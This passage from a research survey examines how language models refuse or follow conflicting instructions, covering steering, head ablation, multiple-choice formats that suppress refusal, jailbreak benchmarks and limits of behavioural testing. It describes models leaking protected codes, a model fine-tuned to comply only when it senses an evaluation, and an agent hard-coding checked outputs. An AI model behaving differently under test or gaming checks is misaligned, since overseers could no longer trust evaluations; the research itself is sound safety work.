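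In a follow-up, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's. In those heads, they amplified what the model had stored for the system's tokens and weakened what it had stored for the user's. On one set of prompts, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's compliance with the system message from 4.9% to 92.0%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message instead raised it to only 31.7%.

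The model must therefore have processed the system's instruction well enough to follow it, even in cases where it normally didn't. However, the researchers' program had to identify which tokens belonged to which instruction, so the result doesn't show that the model represented which one had priority. Part of the gain may also come from weakening the user's competing instruction.

### Failures in written reasoning

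Reasoning models provide another kind of evidence, because their written reasoning may mention the rule they go on to break. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) sorted failures by the step at which the reasoning or reply went wrong. A model could miss an instruction, prioritize the wrong one, or reach the right decision and then write a reply that violated it.

The safety tests included attempts to make a model reveal a protected code or grant access without permission. Gemma 4 31B rarely failed. Qwen3.6 35B mostly identified the instructions but prioritised the wrong one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right decision but then didn't follow it. In one example, a user asked the model to rewrite its system message as pseudocode. Its reasoning included the requirement to keep the secret code out of the reply, but the pseudocode contained it.

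The model seems to have carried out the rewriting task without applying its own decision to the text it was copying. This is hard to explain as a failure to detect the rule, and the reasoning doesn't suggest that the model decided the user's request was more important. But written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a network computes, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as diagnostic evidence.

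A model can also detect a conflict when asked about it and still fail to act on it. The researchers told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and later asked for a reply in French. Compliance with the English rule fell from 61.7% after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. Over that range, the model identified the conflict almost perfectly when asked to check for one in a separate prompt. As with Mythos 5, the question itself may have prompted the judgment.

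### When a model must answer with a letter

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of a conflict between format and safety. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version by removing the answer options and rewording questions that depended on them. They then asked each model every open-ended question several times and recorded how often it refused.

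Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time in the open version, and Qwen3 8B only about 1%. In the multiple-choice version, both models almost always gave a letter, even for questions that Llama usually refused in the open version. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as other questions. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would refuse to share the same knowledge in an ordinary conversation.

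The researchers then estimated each layer's prediction of the next word using a tuned lens, a small trained conversion from a layer's activations to an estimate of the model's final output. In Llama, the correct letter became likely at layers 15 to 18, while the probability of "I", which usually begins its refusals, stayed near zero. In the open version, "I" became more likely gradually, from about layer 11 to layer 25. Qwen showed the same contrast, with the letter emerging at layers 22 to 25 and the refusal word at layers 16 to 35.

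Each version had its own lens, which complicates the comparison. The multiple-choice lens was trained on prompts to which the model almost never replies "I". Its training therefore included few examples of early refusal signals, and it might miss a weak one.

At layer 11 of Llama, questions that the model usually refused in open form had a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a cosine of only about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. This is evidence against the idea that refusal reaches its usual strength and is then outweighed by the tendency to answer with a letter.

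Epifantsev and colleagues propose that the quick choice of a letter prevents the slower refusal from forming, but the order of events doesn't fit this well. The refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, several layers before the letter emerged. They also measured the refusal signal at the fifth-last token of the prompt and the letter at the last token. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing the model computed at the last token could have weakened the refusal signal, and something else in the multiple-choice prompt must have done so.

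### Removing the letter heads

The strongest evidence for competition comes from an ablation. Epifantsev and colleagues ranked Llama's attention heads by how much they directly raised the scores of A, B, C and D. They then ablated the top ten on questions that the model usually refused in open form:

| Heads ablated | Probability of the correct letter | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.77 | 0.007–0.008 |
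| Top ten letter heads | 0.64–0.65 | About 0.05 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | Little change | Little change |

The letter heads do reduce the chance of a refusal, but the letter was still far more likely. Part of the increase in the probability of "I" may also be arithmetic, because probabilities must add up to 1. If the four letters share 99% of the probability and "I" has 0.75%, an ablation that cuts the letters' weight to a fifth and changes nothing else raises "I" to 0.75 / (19.8 + 1) = 3.6%, almost five times its original probability, although the signal for refusal is the same. Measuring the score of "I" before the model converts scores into probabilities would separate the two effects.

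In Qwen3 8B, ablating the letter heads did not restore refusal. The model's cosines with the refusal direction were close to zero in both versions, and only 67 questions were available for the comparison. The researchers call the Qwen results suggestive and base their causal claim on Llama alone.

A simpler experiment had a much larger effect. Llama received the dangerous questions with their answer options, but under varying instructions. When the instructions didn't demand a letter, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Adding the demand lowered it to about 0.05, while a sentence that only described the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Three different wordings gave similar results, and it made no difference whether the demand was in the system message or the user message.

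So the answer options alone didn't prevent refusal. The format demand also didn't need the developer's authority to prevent refusal in Llama, so this case differs from a conflict between system and user. The model still leaned towards refusal when it saw the same questions and options without the demand, so it was clearly able to recognise them as dangerous. The study measured a refusal direction and not a separate harm signal, so it is unknown whether the model still recognised the danger when the demand was present.

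Perhaps the model detects the harm but has no permitted way to decline. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that offered only harmful options. Adding "I refuse to answer" as a fifth option cut the rate of harmful answers from 34.3% to 1.3% in GPT-4o, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The lack of a refusal option seems to explain most of GPT-4o's failures but few of Llama's.

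### Instructions that leave room for refusal

An instruction can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request even when the model could follow the instruction and still refuse. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests made several types and sizes of model refuse less often. A request for British spelling, for instance, would be neutral, since a model can refuse in British spelling.

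The paper examined the activations of Qwen3 1.7B, a small model. The neutral instructions shifted the directions associated with refusal. When these instructions were present, a steering vector computed from prompts without them did not restore refusal, but vectors related to the instructions did.

Adding more of the usual refusal signal did not restore refusal, as it should have if the neutral instruction had simply outweighed it. This suggests that the instruction changed how the model represents the request or its refusal. The vectors that did restore refusal may have cancelled that change. If a refusal direction comes from ordinary requests, a low score on a conflict prompt could therefore mean either that refusal is weak or that the model now represents it differently.

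In an appendix to their study of attention heads, Zhou and colleagues ablated a safety head in Llama 2 7B, then gave the model a long system message telling it to be harmless, followed by a harmful request. In the examples they show, the model repeated part of its system message instead of refusing or complying.

A simple balance between refusing and helping doesn't predict this, because weakening one side should favour the other. But these are selected examples, and disabling a head by averaging its attention can have side effects. An automatic count could easily have missed the failure, because the study's scoring treats any reply containing words such as "harmful" or "unethical" as a refusal, and a system message about safety is likely to contain them.

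Zhou and colleagues also tested the ablation with a much simpler system message, which only called the model a helpful assistant. Llama 2 answered none of the harmful requests in three test sets before the ablation and more than 30% afterwards. So losing a safety head does not usually make the model repeat the prompt. The long system message may matter because it can produce refusals by itself. Two base models with no safety training refused almost every harmful request when the researchers gave them a similar message with example conversations.

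### Measuring harm under conflict

To test whether a conflicting instruction hides harm from a model, researchers have to measure the harm signal with and without that instruction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* offers a template for this test in its study of languages. It computed separate harm directions for English and several Indian languages. At layer 11, the average cosine was 0.95 between the Indian languages' directions and 0.90 between those and the English direction, although refusal varied by language. A model can therefore represent harm similarly across languages but refuse unevenly. However, the harm signal was stronger in English, so similar directions don't guarantee equally good detection.

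For the letter experiment, a researcher could train a harm probe on ordinary requests and apply it to the same WMDP questions with and without the demand for a letter. The last token of the question would be a good place to read the probe, since Cao and colleagues found that the harm signal there persists even when refusal weakens. The demand would have to come before the question, because a later instruction can't affect the activations at that token. The researcher could also apply the probe to harmless exam questions with and without the same demand, to measure how much the format alone changes its score.

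If the harm signal fell to the level seen for the harmless questions, the demand would be interfering with detection. If it stayed strong, Llama's weak refusal signal would have to come from a later step. The demand might, for instance, stop detected harm from activating refusal, rather than outweighing an active refusal signal or leaving it too little time to build.

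## What behaviour alone can show about the mechanism

Researchers who can't read a model's activations can't run a harm probe on it, so they must rely on its replies. Replies can rule out some explanations of how a model refuses. But different mechanisms can produce exactly the same replies, and then no number of prompts will show which one the model has.

### Two rules and five detectors

A property of a model is identifiable from a kind of data if any two models that differ in the property also produce different data. Whether a refusal rule is identifiable from replies can depend on the prompts. Suppose two models give every request a violence score and a fraud score. Model A refuses when the scores add up to 1 or more, and model B refuses when either score reaches 1.

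| Violence score | Fraud score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| 1 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Refuses | Answers |

Many benchmarks put each harmful request in a single category. If the score for the other category were always zero, A and B would agree on the whole benchmark, however large it was. More realistically, the main score might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 0.1. The models would then disagree on 5% of requests, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. If both scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would disagree on half. So replies can distinguish A from B if researchers think to include requests that mix the two categories.

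Model C has five copies of A's detector and refuses when at least three of them activate. Because the copies are identical, C gives the same reply as A to every possible prompt. But removing A's single detector ends its refusals, while C keeps refusing until a researcher removes three of its copies.

Random errors wouldn't reveal that C has five detectors either. Suppose each copy adds its own noise to the score. At least three of the five scores exceed the threshold exactly when the median does, so C behaves like a model with one detector whose score is distributed like that median. An outsider might notice that C makes unusually few mistakes, but couldn't tell whether it has five ordinary detectors or one good one.

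### When one threshold looks like two

A researcher might try to test whether refusal is centralised by making a model more cautious and comparing the effect across categories of harm. The reasoning is that lowering a single central threshold should have the same effect in every category, so unequal effects would suggest separate mechanisms. On this reasoning, if a stricter system message lowered the criterion c by 0.5 for violence and by 0.25 for fraud, the two categories would seem to have separate mechanisms.

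One threshold could produce both shifts, because the unit of c is one standard deviation of the model's evidence, and that may differ between categories. If the standard deviation is σ and the model refuses above a threshold t, measured from the midpoint between the averages for safe and unsafe requests, then

c = t / σ

Lowering t by 0.5 therefore lowers c by 0.5 where σ is 1, and by 0.25 where σ is 2. In the table, t falls from 0.5 to 0, and d' is 2 in both categories:

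| Category | σ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1 | 0.50 → 0 | 69% → 84% | 7% → 16% |
| Fraud | 2 | 0.25 → 0 | 77% → 84% | 11% → 16% |

Refusals of unsafe requests rise about twice as much for violence as for fraud, even though only one number in the model has changed. Equal increases would be no better evidence of a single threshold, because a system message could lower two separate thresholds by the same amount.

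Trying several system messages would be more informative. If one threshold controls both categories and σ stays the same, the shift for violence should be twice the shift for fraud for every message. A message that affected only violence and another that affected only fraud would break this pattern. This still wouldn't establish that the model has two thresholds, because a message about fraud might change how the model scores fraudulent requests without moving a shared threshold.

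### Double dissociation

Psychologists have long argued about how to interpret a similar pattern in people with brain damage. Bullinaria describes two patients with reading problems in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. One could read every regular word and made-up word in a test but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Such a pair of opposite deficits, called a double dissociation, seems to show that the brain has one module for spelling rules and another for whole words, and that each patient had damage to a different one.

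Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found the same kind of pattern in an artificial neural network that pronounced words via their meanings and had no separable components. Some damage mainly affected abstract words, and other damage mainly affected concrete ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections, which loop back, while the abstract words depended more on the feed-forward connections. Damage to either kind of connection therefore hurt one class of words more, although both classes used both kinds.

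Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. On this view, a distributed network large enough to avoid small-scale artefacts should show a deficit in only one direction, with irregular words suffering more than regular ones. But Bullinaria also obtained a double dissociation without modules, between common irregular words and rare regular ones. A double dissociation can also arise when two tasks draw on the same resource differently, so that people do better at one task after mild damage and at the other after severe damage.

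Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism and attributes its apparent double dissociations to the tails of a bell curve. The same could easily happen in a study of refusal that ablated hundreds of attention heads and reported the two with the most contrasting effects. Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't reliable as a general principle and that researchers should judge each case in light of other evidence.

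Complete access to a system doesn't prevent this mistake. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the processor of an early Atari console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happens to need and another doesn't. Jonas and Kording therefore consider it "grossly misleading" to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

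In the same way, an attention head whose removal stops only refusals about weapons isn't necessarily specific to weapons. It may do something more general that happened to be required for the weapons prompts in the test. Jonas and Kording suggest that their results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. For refusal, the nearest equivalent is a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. A researcher who has only the model's replies is in a weaker position than these experimenters, who could at least choose which part to damage.

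### Different mechanisms, same behaviour

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if two models behave identically throughout a finite test and differently elsewhere, no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it matters because a model may respond to signs that someone is testing it.

In a toy example, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The bridge across the lava has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the later ones. One agent always avoids the lava, another relies on the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. All three pass the test, but the second and third are dangerous for different reasons. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation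 and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

The paper gives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and ordinary use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest possible difference between situations in the probability of any kind of response, such as refusal. I is how much information the model's input gives about which situation it is in, measured in nats. If I is 0.02, refusal rates can differ by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the model can always tell which situation it is in, I is 0.69 and the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. I covers everything the model sees, so odd-looking benchmark prompts raise it even if they never mention a test. Good results are therefore more trustworthy when tests resemble real use.

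More realistic tests might expose the dangerous agents, but they could never distinguish model A from model C. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a pair in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. One small network contains loops, while the other passes its signal along a one-way chain. At a chosen delay, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input. An experimenter who records one internal unit can expect to need about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is, compared with about four trials when recording all four units.

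He and colleagues derive a minimum cost for any such claim:

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

α is the acceptable probability of wrongly asserting the claim, and D* is the information per trial that distinguishes the network from the nearest one for which the claim is false. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0. Reaching 3.0 in 17 trials requires about 0.18 nats per trial. Inputs and outputs at that delay provide no information about which network it is, so D* is 0 and the experiment would never end.

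Ordinary training produces less exact versions of the same problem. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia 160M, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. The models had to complete a sentence with the name that had appeared once, not the one that had appeared twice, and all ten were 91% to 99% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that could carry the answer, meaning that swapping in the set's outputs from another prompt changed the model's answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, three runs needed three, and the smallest set found in the remaining run had five. The accuracy scores alone would not have revealed these differences, just as similar refusals did not reveal the different layouts that Liu and colleagues reported in Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

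### Different circuits, same mechanism

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count one mechanism as two. They often treat two different circuits as two mechanisms, where a circuit is a set of components and connections that can perform a task largely without the rest of the network. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on a simple copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models and varied how common the copied tokens were in the training data.

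The differences between the circuits for rare and common tokens had little to do with the tokens. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits, and connections found with only one kind also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most kinds of token were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The search method seems to pick one of many sets of connections that work equally well.

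Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and used ablation to confirm that the two rules relied on different components. This time the circuits differed in function as well as in structure. A claim that two refusal circuits are separate mechanisms needs the same kind of test, in which researchers run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other.

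### What behavioural tests do well

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that when a behavioural test is uninformative, the solution is often a better behavioural test. Two coding agents may both pass a developer's checks, although one has fixed the general problem and the other has hard-coded the outputs being checked. The developer could tell these strategies apart from the edits, but not from the pass rate. Likewise, a few mixed requests can distinguish models A and B when the refusal rate on an ordinary benchmark can't.

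Cherep and colleagues regard interpretability as complementary to behavioural study. They note that findings about a network's internals are hard to translate into general descriptions of how it will behave in new settings. For many purposes the internals don't matter. A developer who wants to know how often users will get dangerous help can treat A and C as the same model. The difference matters when someone changes the model, for example by fine-tuning it or removing components, because C might keep refusing after damage that would stop A from refusing.

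Studies of internals also depend on behavioural tests, since researchers judge most ablations by how the model's replies change. Several problems in earlier studies of refusal came from measuring behaviour poorly. For example, lists of phrases misclassified replies, and judges scored incoherent text as harmful help.

### Three training methods compared

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* makes a stronger claim for interpretability, concluding that refusal circuits "predict vulnerability profiles that standard behavioral evaluation cannot detect". It compares nine models, made by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with each of three methods (plain imitation, imitation with written reasoning, and preference training). The data were not perfectly matched, because preference training used a different set of 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for the other two methods.

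The circuits varied with the training method. In Llama, training with reasoning caused a shift from an attention head to a feed-forward layer, while preference training spread the effects over several feed-forward layers. In Gemma, the effects were fairly even across all the components tested after imitation or preference training, but a few feed-forward layers stood out after training with reasoning. In Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated under all three methods, and the top-ranked one stayed in the top five every time the researchers resampled the prompts. But after training with reasoning, that layer suppressed refusal instead of promoting it.

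The nine models also behaved differently:

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
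| Gemma, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised as something else. One benchmark alone could miss a difference between training methods. For example, Qwen gave nearly the same WildJailbreak result after imitation with and without reasoning, but refused 24% of harmless requests in one case and 62% in the other. In every model family, behaviour separates each pair of training methods on at least one of the three benchmarks, where their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

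The vulnerability profiles are behavioural results too. The researchers divided the StrongREJECT prompts into seven classes of 60 and counted how often each class succeeded. After plain imitation, Llama and Gemma failed mostly on requests that framed the task misleadingly, which succeeded up to 65% of the time in Llama. Qwen failed more often on requests with disguised text. An overall average would hide this difference, but breaking the scores down by class shows it without access to activations.

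The circuits also don't predict the profiles very well. The paper attributes the weakness of Llama and Gemma after plain imitation to their reliance on attention heads. That fits Llama, where one head had the largest effect, but Gemma had similar weaknesses even though its effects were spread evenly and a feed-forward layer ranked first. Preference training gave Gemma a similarly even circuit, yet that version resisted every StrongREJECT attack.

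Qwen's weakness probably came from its original training. The base model failed on more than 70% of requests with disguised text before any of the three methods was applied. It may have been able to read disguised text that its safety training didn't cover, which is the second of the two explanations in *Jailbroken*. After preference training, 11 of the 60 prompts in one of these classes still worked. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%.

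The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that grouping models by their WildJailbreak scores would misjudge which ones are similar internally. Plain imitation and imitation with reasoning gave similar scores in Llama and Qwen, while preference training gave different ones. But in all three model families, the refusal directions after plain imitation and preference training were closer to each other than either was to the direction after imitation with reasoning. Part of this difference may arise because Gemma and Qwen, once trained with reasoning, write out their reasoning before they answer. Their activations at the end of a prompt may therefore reflect preparation for a chain of thought rather than a refusal.

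It is also unclear how many of the differences between circuits are differences in mechanism. The study didn't test whether one model's circuit would work in another, and some of its component rankings were unstable. For Gemma, rankings from resampled prompts had an average correlation with the original ranking of 0.45 after plain imitation and 0.39 after preference training, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning. When components have nearly equal effects, their order means little.

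Activations did show where to intervene, which replies couldn't. In the version of Gemma trained with reasoning, the researchers steered towards refusal at the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations, and the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the layers with the largest patching effects lowered it only from 38.0% to 32.8%, so a layer's influence under patching was a poor guide to where to steer.

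*Objective Matters* (2026), a purely behavioural study, also found differences between training methods. Models fine-tuned with different methods were about equally vulnerable to attack after training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but their vulnerability diverged sharply with more data. The preference-training method used in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* was among those that left models least vulnerable. Behavioural tests can therefore detect an effect of the training method, but only once training has gone far enough to change the replies.

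### Four kinds of access

The models from the beginning of this section can be used to rank what different kinds of access can settle:

| Access | What it adds | Can it separate A from B? | Can it separate A from C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | How often the model refuses each prompt | Yes, with mixed prompts | No |
| Token probabilities | The same information from fewer queries | Yes, with mixed prompts | No |
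| Fine-tuning | Which behaviours change together | Yes, with mixed prompts | Not reliably |
| Activations | What the model computes, and what follows when a researcher changes it | Yes | Yes |

Token probabilities let researchers test a model with far fewer queries. If a model begins a refusal once in 1,000 replies, a researcher needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one, while a single query can give the probability directly. Researchers could also estimate that probability by collecting enough replies, but neither method can distinguish two models with the same probabilities on every prompt.

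An outsider with fine-tuning access can change a model without seeing inside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't have caused it.

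The original GPT-4o didn't give such answers, so prompting it would not have revealed that training on one behaviour would change the other. The experiment shows that the two are connected, but not how. They might share a component, or the training might have changed many separate components. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) later took a direction from the activations of one model with this problem and found that removing it also reduced the misbehaviour of models fine-tuned on other narrow data. This suggests a shared representation, although many components could still contribute to it, as they may to the refusal direction.

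Fine-tuning might not separate A from C, because training that weakens one of C's detectors would probably weaken its four copies as well. A model's replies may also not reveal what fine-tuning has changed. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless material, they could tell from the replies that refusals had weakened, but they needed the activations to see that the harm signal at the request had survived.

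Access to activations is the most informative kind, especially if the experimenter can also change them. He et al. found that when an experimenter can't record every unit, very different networks can produce identical recordings, even with unlimited data. In one such case, setting a hidden unit to a chosen value was enough to tell two networks apart.

Different interventions also measure different things. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, describes many of them with one equation:

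ỹ = Ax + w

Each row of A records which components the researcher changed and by how much, and ỹ contains the measured responses. The unknown x contains the effects the researcher wants to recover, in the simplest case one number per component. The term w is the part of the response that x does not predict. A gradient estimates the effects of very small changes and can be inaccurate for large ones. The researcher can detect interactions between components only by changing several together or by measuring how the effect of one depends on another.

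In model C, for example, the separate effects of the five detectors are all zero. Erramilli looked for interactions between components in the refusals of Qwen2.5 7B. After a simple calibration, adding up the components' separate effects explained 98.3% of the variation in the model's responses to new interventions. Including interactions between pairs brought no detectable improvement, so the components tested showed no sign of backing each other up in pairs. In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, including an interaction between two groups of heads did improve the predictions.

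Some claims about refusal take few queries to establish with this kind of access. In five models, He and colleagues needed 120 to 200 queries to certify that removing one direction stops a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of such requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Smaller experiments are risky when a result is close to the cut-off. In tests on attention heads, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38% of the time.

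Showing that no smaller group would work takes much more work, because a researcher has to rule out every alternative. On the tasks where He and colleagues searched for small sets of heads, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. To prove that C needs three detectors to refuse, a researcher would have to find one group of three that works and then rule out every pair of components in the network.
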